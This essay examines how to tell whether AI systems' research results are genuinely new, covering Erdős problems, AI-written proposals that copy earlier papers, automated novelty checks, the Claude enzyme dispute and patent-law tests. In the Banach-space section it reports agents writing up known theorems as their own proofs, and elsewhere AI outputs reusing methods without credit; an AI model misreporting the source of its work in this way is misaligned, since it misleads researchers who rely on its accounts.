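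In practice, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their part of that paper, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. It doesn't necessarily mean that mathematicians have tried the problem and failed. Erdős's questions are scattered over many sources, and so are their solutions. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

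### Ten solutions that were already in print

Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, about every problem marked open. They gave it a link to the problem or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, despite the label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems (for one of them, only to the second of its two parts) and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke checked the references by hand and found none that it had invented, although it sometimes overstated partial progress.

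The solutions had gone unnoticed for different reasons. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that poses many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. Any of the citing papers might contain the answer, and nobody wants to read them all. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt.

With problem 515, the difficulty was vocabulary. It concerns an entire function $f$, which is a function of a complex variable that is smooth everywhere, and asks whether some path to infinity makes

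$$\int_\gamma |f(z)|^{-\lambda}\,dz$$

finite for every $\lambda>0$. A paper from 1984 answers this, but it mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and its theorem is about integrals of $e^{-F(z)}$ for any subharmonic function $F$. (A function is subharmonic if its value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle.) To connect the two, you have to notice that $|f(z)|^{-\lambda}$ equals $e^{-F(z)}$ when $F(z)=\lambda\log|f(z)|$, and that this $F$ is subharmonic. You also have to read the paper's definitions closely, because $\log|f(z)|$ drops to minus infinity wherever $f$ is zero and some definitions exclude that. A search for the integral in the problem would probably have missed the paper.

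Problem 1043 asks whether a certain region of the plane, defined by a polynomial, always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that it doesn't, by giving a region whose projections are all longer than 2.386. But his answer was a brief remark between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper didn't mention it. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper he wrote in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

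For problem 750, the partial result that GPT-5 reported wasn't quite in the relevant paper, but it follows from the paper by an easy step that a search engine can't supply. The paper showed that in certain graphs, any $m$ points include at least $(1-\varepsilon)m$ that can be split into two parts, with no two points in the same part joined. The larger part has at least half of those points, which is what Erdős wanted.

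### The October 2025 correction

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI and a co-author of the paper, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's first author, who had also promoted the result, clarified that the model had found solutions in the literature. The paper, published in November, describes them that way too.

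The announcement presented a database label as a fact about mathematics. It also drew attention away from the usefulness of the solutions GPT-5 found, each of which could save someone from working on a problem that was already solved.

Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others then began noting on the site when GPT-5 or another model had searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a note a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in print. How reliable it is depends on how people ask. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. The model argued for a wrong answer for a while, then produced an elegant proof of one half of the correct answer, and they found the other half themselves. They soon learned that Noga Alon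 had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of GPT-5's half. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. So it makes sense to ask for a search separately, even if the model has just written a proof without mentioning a source.

### Problem 728

In January 2026, problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that the website's community regarded as fully solved by AI systems on their own, with no known earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a readable version of the proof and describes how it came about.

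The problem is about factorials, such as $5!=5\times4\times3\times2\times1$. It asks how large the gap $k=a+b-n$ can be if

$$a!\,b!\ \text{ divides }\ n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

The problem is too easy as stated. If $b=n$, both sides equal $a!\,n!$, and the gap is $a$, which can be as large as you like. Erdős must have meant to exclude such cases, but the wording on the website did not make clear how.

On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, had used it to produce a proof in Lean. People on the forum pointed out that the problem was vague and that Barreto had settled only one reading of it. They agreed to treat his proof as a partial result and worked out which version should count as the problem. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version. Its answer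 was yes, and by the next day Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version.

In that version, the theorem covers any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and ½. For each such choice, the divisibility holds for infinitely many triples $a$, $b$, $n$ in which the gap $k$ lies between $C_1\log n$ and $C_2\log n$, and both $a$ and $b$ lie between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$.

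In other words, the gap can be roughly any multiple of $\log n$, even when $a$ and $b$ stay well below $n$.

The proof sets $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$, which turns the condition into

$$\binom{m+k}{k}\ \text{ divides }\ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

For example, with $m=5$ and $k=2$ the two numbers are 21 and 252, and $252=12\times21$. The proof for much larger numbers is to show that each prime $p$ divides the second number at least as often as the first. Kummer proved that the number of times $p$ divides the second number, $\binom{2m}{m}$, is the number of carries when you add $m$ to itself in base $p$. The number 5 is written 12 in base 3, and adding 12 to 12 gives 101 with two carries, so 3 divides 252 exactly twice.

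The proof therefore needs an $m$ that produces many carries in every relevant base and for which none of the numbers $m+1,\dots,m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. Counting the values of $m$ between $M$ and $2M$ that fail either condition shows that, for large $M$, there are too few to fill the range, so at least one suitable $m$ remains.

Lean's check couldn't show whether this was the right theorem, since the first, partial result had passed the same check. People on the forum also had to determine how much a person had contributed. For a time, they thought the second proof relied on a human mathematician's observation, but Barreto explained that it didn't, and Tao vouched that the result was autonomous. Boris Alexeev then used Aristotle to simplify the formal proof, and Sothanaphan turned that version into ordinary mathematics with a lot of help from ChatGPT.

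A forum member called KoishiChan searched the literature and found no earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that people said AI had solved, which makes this result more convincing than the same result from someone who had never found one. Sothanaphan still writes that an earlier solution may exist, and claims only that nobody had found one by 27 January 2026, the date of the write-up.

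In 1968 the journal *Elemente der Mathematik* published solutions to a similar problem by Erdős. They show that for a small enough constant $C$, with $k$ equal to $C\log m$ rounded down, the product $(m+1)(m+2)\cdots(m+k)$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost every $m$. Since $\binom{m+k}{k}$ is that product divided by $k!$, it also divides $\binom{2m}{m}$. If the forum had asked only for a gap of some small multiple of $\log n$, the 1968 solutions would already have implied the answer. They can't give every multiple, because Erdős proved that under the stronger condition the gap never exceeds a fixed multiple of $\log n$. The claim that the result is new therefore depends on being able to choose any constants.

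The forum learned something from a specialist, Carl Pomerance, that the search had not turned up. Pomerance had studied the divisors of $\binom{2m}{m}$ in a 2015 paper, also using Kummer's theorem. On 11 January he replied to forum members that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his old argument and adding a lemma, which turned out to be identical to one in the machine proof. He then wrote this up in a note, with slightly stronger bounds than the first general version of the machine's result. So the theorem is new to the literature as far as anyone knows, but the method is fairly similar to one that Pomerance had already published. Sothanaphan says this in the abstract.

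### Counting new and old solutions

Tao and other contributors keep a public register of what AI has done on Erdős problems. It separates standalone results, for which nobody has found an earlier solution, from results for which an earlier solution turned up afterwards, and it lists literature searches separately. In January 2026, Tao counted eight problems on which AI systems had made meaningful progress on their own and six on which they had found earlier research and built on it. These counts can change, because someone may yet find an earlier solution for a result now listed as standalone, and no search can rule that out.

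The register records what people chose to report, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. Google DeepMind produced better figures when it ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems marked open. Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Its checking step removed most of the answers before people graded the rest.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
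| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that people could grade clearly | 200 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Of these, already solved in the literature | 8 |
| Of these, apparently new | 5 |

Later accounts, including *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), put the number of autonomous solutions at four.

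Someone who checked only whether the proofs were correct would have announced 63 solutions. But 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the problem that made it trivial or missed its point, much like the case $b=n$ in problem 728. Eight of the remaining 13 were already in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes the long time many of these problems stayed unsolved to scattered literature and ambiguous wording, and the figures fit that explanation well.

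Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. Most of the 13 count because a solution was already in print, and the 700 problems range from neglected exercises to questions that specialists have tried and failed to answer. The 63 correct answers out of 200 aren't a success rate either, because Aletheia had already filtered out the answers it marked as wrong.

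### Open questions in Banach space theory

Erdős problems are unusual because they have a website that many people check. Most open questions appear in the last section of a paper, where perhaps a few dozen people ever read them. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) looked for such questions in the theory of Banach spaces, which are vector spaces, often infinite-dimensional, with a suitable notion of length.

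Their program scanned papers for phrases such as "Question", "we ask" and "we do not know" and put 1,433 papers in a queue. AI agents then read the relevant passages and tried to answer the questions. They first checked whether the answer appeared a few pages later in the same paper, which happened often enough that this check became a rule. They also searched for earlier results, particularly before calling anything a full solution.

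| Outcome | Records |
|---|---|
| Claimed full solution | 126 |
| Claimed counterexample | 102 |
| Partial result | 211 |
| Result that depends on an unproved step | 14 |
| Another paper explicitly answers the question | 140 |
| An existing theorem implies the answer | 116 |

The last two rows total 256 records, more than the 228 claimed solutions and counterexamples above them. The table leaves out 41 results that had already gone to human review. The authors verified 31 of these and rejected 10.

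The 116 implied answers are the hardest kind to find because no paper says that it answers the question. An agent had to restate the question and then notice that a known theorem covers it, as with Erdős problem 515. People who search only for the question's wording would miss nearly half of the earlier answers this project found.

The counts are rough because they come from the agents' own labels. Some agents had found a theorem in the literature and written it up as if they had proved it, which is one reason the authors introduced separate categories. The authors also say that their searches were not exhaustive and that a result classed as new may already exist in other terminology or follow from a more general theorem.

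Searching for earlier discoveries matters more as the number of claims grows. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) looked at mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI. They found 717 records of named open problems and classed 510 as fully resolved. These labels follow the papers' own descriptions, and nobody checked them independently. Some of the 510 are probably rediscoveries, but there is no good estimate of how many.

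### How experts miss copied ideas

Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell whether two ideas are the same, and people often judge novelty by asking experts to score it. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than those written by people. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) suspected that the experts had missed copying because nobody had asked them to look for it.

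Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts in language processing 50 documents written by AI: 36 new proposals made with Si's method, four proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The experts had to assume that each document might be plagiarised and search for the source. They scored the overlap from 1 (a completely original idea) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose papers had been identified as sources and adjusted the scores based on their replies.

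Those authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. Two of the four published examples from Si's study were among the confirmed cases. One proposed to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had called the same thing a "weighted adjacency matrix". The rest of the method matched the earlier paper's step by step, but the reviewers in Si's study had not noticed the overlap.

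Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that experts told to find plagiarism may see too much of it. In four cases, the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. The sample was also small and drawn from one field. But the experts had limited time and may have missed sources, so the true rate could be higher. The confirmed cases are hard to dismiss because the people who confirmed them knew the original work best.

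### Automatic novelty checks

All the proposals that scored 5 had passed an automatic check for earlier work. In Si's method, a language model writes queries for the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, picks the ten most similar papers and compares the proposal with each one. The check removed only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 published papers, 40 in each of 12 topics, and tested whether several detectors would catch them. They tested OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, on only 36 copies each.

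| Detector | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model that has the source paper in front of it | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model that searches Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model that relies on memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

OpenScholar and Turnitin caught none of the copies. The models could usually recognise a copy when they had the original to compare it with, so their main difficulty was finding the original. GPT-4o scored better from memory, possibly because it had written the copies. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an original one.

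These models date from 2024, and GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems suggests that newer ones search much better. But a better model won't help if the program around it wrongly treats an empty search as proof that an idea is new. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the AI Scientist on ways to make recommendation software use less energy. For each idea, the system could run up to ten searches on Semantic Scholar and see up to ten results from each. If it found no clear match, it labelled the idea novel.

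The AI Scientist labelled all twelve ideas in the test as novel, ten of its own and two that the researchers had supplied. One of its own was micro-batching, a well-known way to train a model on small portions of data. One of the supplied ideas was "e-fold cross-validation", which other papers on Semantic Scholar already described under that exact name. The system ran an experiment on it and wrote a manuscript that cited none of those papers. Beel and colleagues blame the errors on keyword matching without any deeper reading. In earlier trials, the system had occasionally labelled an idea as not novel. The evaluation covers only one topic and one set-up.

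Other automatic checks give a number instead of a yes or no. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), a survey of these checks, ScholarEval compares a research plan with each paper it retrieves and averages the results on a scale from −10 to +10. NovaScore, which works on news documents, splits a text into small units of content and looks for similar units in a collection the experimenter chooses. A source missing from the retrieved papers or the chosen collection can't lower either score, though both scores can seem more precise than the AI Scientist's label.

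## Telling recall and recombination from a new idea

Even a thorough search of the literature can't show where a system got its result. The system may have recalled it from an obscure source that everyone missed, or a user may have typed in the key idea. The system may also have combined standard steps that any specialist would recognise, in which case the result is new but the method isn't.

### Training dates and withheld answers

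The direct test for recall would be to search the model's training data, but the companies behind the leading language models don't publish that data, so people rely on dates instead. If a model's training data stops in June and the first solution to a problem appears in August, the model can't have learned that solution in training.

This rules out only the August solution. The model could still have read an older solution that nobody had connected with the problem, like the 1984 paper that settled Erdős problem 515. A model that can search the web can also look up solutions published after its training.

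A stronger precaution is to use problems whose solutions have never been public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could work on the questions for a week before the answers came out. But *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers didn't grade the results of that round or set rules for how people should use AI, so a good answer could have come from a model, a mathematician or both.

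The organisers ran the second round themselves, with ten new problems. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams had built around publicly available models. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes the solutions as known to the contributors but never posted online. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and that 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade.

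This is good evidence that the systems can prove statements whose proofs they haven't seen. It is weaker evidence of new ideas, because a model can prove a new statement with an old argument, so the referees also assessed how novel each submission was and whether its citations were accurate. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the contributors already had short proofs of all the problems, so the problems may be too easy for current systems.

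Withholding a solution also works only once, since later models can train on it after its release. Even a proof that has never been online may have reached an AI company if its author discussed it with a chatbot.

### Rediscovery with and without the web

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's success comes from looking things up. They collected 110 research questions in mathematics that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, and tested seven AI agents (language models that can use tools) on 40 of them. The agents had three hours per problem to write a proof in Lean. In the "closed-book" condition, they had no access to literature. In the second, they could search only material from before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest known solution. In the third, they could search the live web.

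Comparing a solution's date with a model's training cut-off turned out to be a poor safeguard on its own. For 55 of the 110 questions, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. Yao and colleagues argue that a later model from the same line has in effect seen that solution. They therefore also give a stricter count that excludes problems the model's own line had solved and problems whose solutions appeared on or before its training cut-off.

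Here are the results from the runs in which the test program kept restarting agents that gave up early:

| Model | Closed-book, out of 40 | Closed-book, stricter count | Live web, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
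| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

Across all runs, agents with the live web solved problems 181 times, and in 167 of those cases they had opened a page with a known solution. On Erdős problem 152, for example, agents without the live web failed in all 28 attempts. Agents with it succeeded in 11 of 14, each time after opening the problem's page or its forum thread, which links to a proof. Access to the older literature made no consistent difference, as you would expect if it didn't contain the answers.

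These models may be able to do original mathematics despite their low closed-book scores. Each agent had one attempt per problem in each condition, and may have found an argument it couldn't write in Lean. The Claude and GPT agents also tended to quit within minutes unless made to continue, and GPT-6.1-sol went from 2 solutions to 7 when the test program restarted it. But 44 of the 53 successes without the live web came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions. Anyone who announces a machine-made solution should at least say whether the machine could search the web, and publish the log of what it opened.

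### Programs that never saw human games

Self-play removes most of the doubt about recall. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and its own games, so it can't have copied a plan from a grandmaster. This isn't true of every game program. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first trained on records of human games, and only its successors learned without them.

A system trained without human games can still find ideas that people already know, as TD-Gammon did when it rediscovered the split. Two players who study the same game for long enough will find many of the same good moves. To show that an idea is new to people, researchers have to compare it with what people have done, as Schut and colleagues did when they scored AlphaZero's concepts for novelty against human games.

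Designers can also pass on ideas without supplying any games, as Tesauro did with TD-Gammon's hand-made inputs. Such help is much harder to trace in language models because it can come from a prompt, a list of examples or an earlier conversation.

### The enzyme dispute

A dispute in biology shows how hard such help is to trace. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

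The scientists had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20 candidates. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the DNA next to an odd group of the enzymes contained a short sequence repeated at regular intervals. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind much of modern gene editing, has similar repeats. The agents counted the repeats they had found, measured their spacing and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, an article on a Czech technology site, Claude's instructions were to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzymes and didn't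 mention repeats.

According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group found the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but hadn't published them. Meanwhile, he had been using Claude for his work and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system.

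His group had also analysed the 2022 experiment that Claude used as supporting evidence, and had shared that analysis with Claude too. The newspaper's reporters looked at messages, figures and other records, which seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic took his work. In an interview for *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, he gave two possible explanations. Either the model's training data included information about his work, or the search relied on more scientific knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He now thinks the second is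 more plausible.

If Mestre is right, people in the field already knew about the repeats, though they may well be new to the literature. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who knew of Mestre's work, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems". Claude's literature search couldn't have found unpublished drafts, but asking specialists could have, depending on which ones were asked. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, read Anthropic's report before its release and called the finding intriguing.

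It is harder to say whether the system was new to Claude. Independent rediscovery is quite possible, because the repeats are in public DNA data, and Mestre accepts that coincidences happen. But he says the system is rare and its repeats are hard to tell from random sequence, so he doubts that agents could have found it so quickly without help.

The help could have come from somewhere other than his drafts. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five example enzymes to start from, and those examples may have steered the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's report are senior molecular biologists.

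Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the agents' logs and the full prompts, which its report didn't include. It could also let an outside auditor check that Mestre's conversations weren't in the training data, and repeat the search with a model whose training ended before he shared the repeats. A simpler test would be to ask Claude, without giving it any tools, about the DNA beside these enzymes. If it described the repeats, that would be strong evidence of recall, provided the model's training ended before the announcement. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence against recall, because a model can fail to state something that still influences its work.

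For every research claim in machine-assisted mathematics, Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping records of this kind, including the model's configuration, the intermediate results and each human intervention. The enzyme case suggests that the records should also cover what the company's model could have learned from other users, so that outsiders don't just have to choose whom to believe.

### How much of the result is new

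Even if the machine neither recalled the result nor got it from a user, it may have combined known techniques in a fairly routine way. The obvious test is to look for the earliest source of each step in the argument and see what has no earlier source. Sometimes that is only the arrangement of the steps, and then someone has to judge how hard the arrangement was to see.

In January 2026 Tao observed that when people solved Erdős problems with some help from AI, the solutions tended to be less difficult or novel the more of the work the AI had done. AI systems working alone produced short proofs that mostly followed a standard technique, and people often found a very similar result already in print. AI systems also improved existing solutions, for example by turning a partial solution into a full one. For moderately complicated and novel solutions, people worked closely with the AI, which supplied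 key steps. People solved the hardest problems by mostly traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as writing code and making pictures.

Tao was describing the solutions that existed in January, and the pattern has weakened since. Bloom, who chose the problems for Epoch AI's study, agrees that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. But he makes an exception for three, which were all famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. One of these is the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI announced in May that an AI had disproved it.

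Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by "a small tweak of existing methods that was previously missed". To reduce this risk, they chose 68 open conjectures in advance, each important enough that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. Even for this selection, they say only that a solution would probably contain important new ideas.

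When Google DeepMind's researchers presented their agent Aletheia in February 2026, they proposed separate scales for the two parts of Tao's trade-off, autonomy and significance. They classify a result as mainly human, collaborative or essentially autonomous. They rate its significance from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough, with publishable research at level 2. They placed none of their own results above level 2.

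Separate scales make it harder to pass off an easy result as important just because a machine found it alone. Scoring still requires judgement, since two experts can agree on every step of a proof and on its history but disagree about whether it deserves a 1 or a 2.

### Patent law's two tests

Patent offices have long had to make this kind of judgement. Mathematical theorems can't be patented, but patent law is useful here because it separates novelty from ingenuity.

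An invention fails the first test, novelty, if a single earlier source discloses every element of it in the same arrangement. An invention that combines elements from two earlier sources therefore passes. An invention fails the second test if it would have been obvious, at the time of the patent application, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. This hypothetical person knows all the relevant earlier work, however obscure, but has only ordinary creativity.

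The US Supreme Court applied the second test to a car pedal in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). The patent claimed an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed pivot. Adjustable pedals with fixed pivots already existed, as did sensors on pivots, and the industry was moving to electronic control. The court held that combining the pedal and sensor was obvious, because each part did what it had always done and the result was predictable.

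Combining old parts isn't always obvious. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the US Supreme Court upheld a patent on a battery made from known materials. The battery performed far better than anyone had reason to expect, and experts at first didn't believe it worked.

Given these cases, it is reasonable to ask of a machine's proof whether a specialist who had read everything relevant would have tried the same combination and expected it to work.

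US law also says that how someone made an invention doesn't count against it, so a long, dull search can lead to a patent just as a flash of insight can. This matters for AI, which Finkelstein told CNN is better at finding a needle in a haystack than at imaginative breakthroughs. A result found by searching still meets the patent standard if no skilled person would have thought to look for it.

Patent law is less helpful on private knowledge. An unpublished draft normally doesn't count as earlier work, so Mestre's manuscript wouldn't defeat a claim to novelty, although the 2023 patent filing could count for whatever it discloses. But US law also requires that the inventor didn't get the idea from someone else. Scientists also need both rules, one to judge whether an idea was already in the public record and another to decide who deserves credit for it.

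### Hindsight and experts who use AI

People find it hard to judge how difficult a solution was to find once they have seen it. In a 2006 study by the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, mock jurors who had been told about an invention were much more likely to call it obvious than those who knew only the problem. Mathematicians probably have the same difficulty. Carl Pomerance said that he could adapt his old argument to Erdős problem 728, but he said this only after a machine's proof was public, so we don't know whether he would have said the same before then.

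Patent law has a few partial remedies. Examiners at the European Patent Office ask whether a skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether they *could* have, because a skilled person could have arrived at many inventions that were not obvious. American courts look for evidence from before the invention, such as failed attempts by others or a long-unmet need. Such evidence supports the novelty of the unit distance result. It doesn't exist for an obscure Erdős problem that nobody had tried to solve, so a long gap between question and answer is only weak evidence that the solution is new.

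It is harder to say what counts as ordinary skill when skilled people use AI. If most specialists can give a problem to a language model and get a proof within an hour, the proof is obvious to them in a practical sense, even if none of them could have found it alone. The US patent office asked for public comments on this issue in 2024. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that the standard should eventually be what an inventive machine would find obvious, and that very little might then be patentable.

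People could test directly whether a new proof is obvious in this sense. Before the proof is public, they could give the problem to several widely available models without hints and count how often the models produce the same argument. If they produce it nearly every time, any competent user could have obtained the proof that the company announced.

However, that standard is wrong for someone who wants to learn from the machine, because an argument that every current model finds immediately may still contain an idea that no person has had. The relevant comparison for the learner is with what people knew and could do without AI. Anyone who claims that an idea is non-obvious should therefore specify the kind of expert to whom it would not have been obvious, and at what date.

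### Later usefulness

Another approach is to wait and see whether other people build on the result. This doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how clever the idea first looked, and it occasionally gives an answer quickly. Pass took only four weeks to build on a step of OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof. The step was therefore useful beyond the original proof, though a known technique could have been just as useful.

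A finding's usefulness usually takes much longer to become clear. Researchers in Japan reported the repeats now called CRISPR in 1987, as an odd feature of a bacterium's DNA, and others showed only in 2012 that the system could be programmed to cut chosen DNA. For most of that time, anyone judging the finding by its usefulness would have called it a curiosity. Anthropic's repeats are at that early stage now, since nobody yet knows what they do.

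## Extracting unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero didn't copy its ideas from human games. A chess player can see its move and the variations that its search considered, but the knowledge behind the move is in thousands of numbers inside the network. Researchers at DeepMind have searched these numbers, first for familiar concepts and then for ones that people may not have.

### Human concepts in the network

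When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether human concepts can be read from these activations.

They chose concepts that a computer can calculate for any position. Some are simple, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. Others come from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose programmers wrote formulas for things like king safety and the mobility of the pieces. For each concept and each layer, McGrath and colleagues trained a linear probe, which tries to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the activations:

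$$\hat c=w_1z_1+w_2z_2+\dots+w_dz_d+b$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_d$ are the layer's activations, and the probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The probes were trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others, while the network stayed fixed.

A probe might succeed only because a concept is easy to read off the board. To rule this out, the researchers ran the same probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. Many concepts were hard to predict from either, but became much easier to predict from AlphaZero's network after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero had rediscovered much of what people teach in chess lessons. The researchers also predicted its evaluations from piece counts alone, and after 128,000 steps the relative values of the pieces were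 close to the conventional ones.

The probes left a lot unexplained, though. For many concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 main blocks, which suggests that the later blocks were used to choose moves or to compute something not on the list of concepts. Late in training, Stockfish's material score even became harder to predict from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into components without using labels, and most of those in later layers remained unexplained. Probes can't explain these components, because someone has to define a concept before a probe can be trained to detect it.

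### From a disagreement to a concept vector

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts without defining them first. The article, the journal version of their 2023 preprint, studies a network of much the same design, though possibly not the same network. They call a concept "a unit of knowledge" and represent it as a concept vector, a direction in the activations of one layer.

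The researchers started with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on Elo, the chess rating system. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% of the points in games between them. The researchers went through AlphaZero's games and kept positions in which the two networks ranked different moves first before any search. In these positions, the stronger version may have learned something late in training that the weaker one lacks.

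A strong preference in a single AlphaZero network isn't necessarily knowledge, because the network may have settled on one of two equally good moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at a point in the Ruy Lopez opening where many players consider Black's two main replies equally good. Two of the networks put about 90% of their probability on one reply, and the remaining two put nearly as much on the other.

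The next step partly deals with this. From each position, AlphaZero runs its tree search, which picks a best line of moves and replies. The researchers compare that line with lines that the search considered and rated lower, and they skip pairs with similar ratings because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They then run every position in both lines through the network, record the activations, and solve this problem:

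$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+}_{t}\ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}_{t,j}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde T$$

- $v$ is the concept vector, with one weight for each activation in the layer.
- $z^{+}_{t}$ holds the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line.
- $z^{-}_{t,j}$ holds the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line that starts at step $j$.
- The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which gives each position a score.
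- $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero.
- $T$ is the length of the line, and $\tilde T=T-5$ is the last step at which a rejected line may start, so that each one has some depth.

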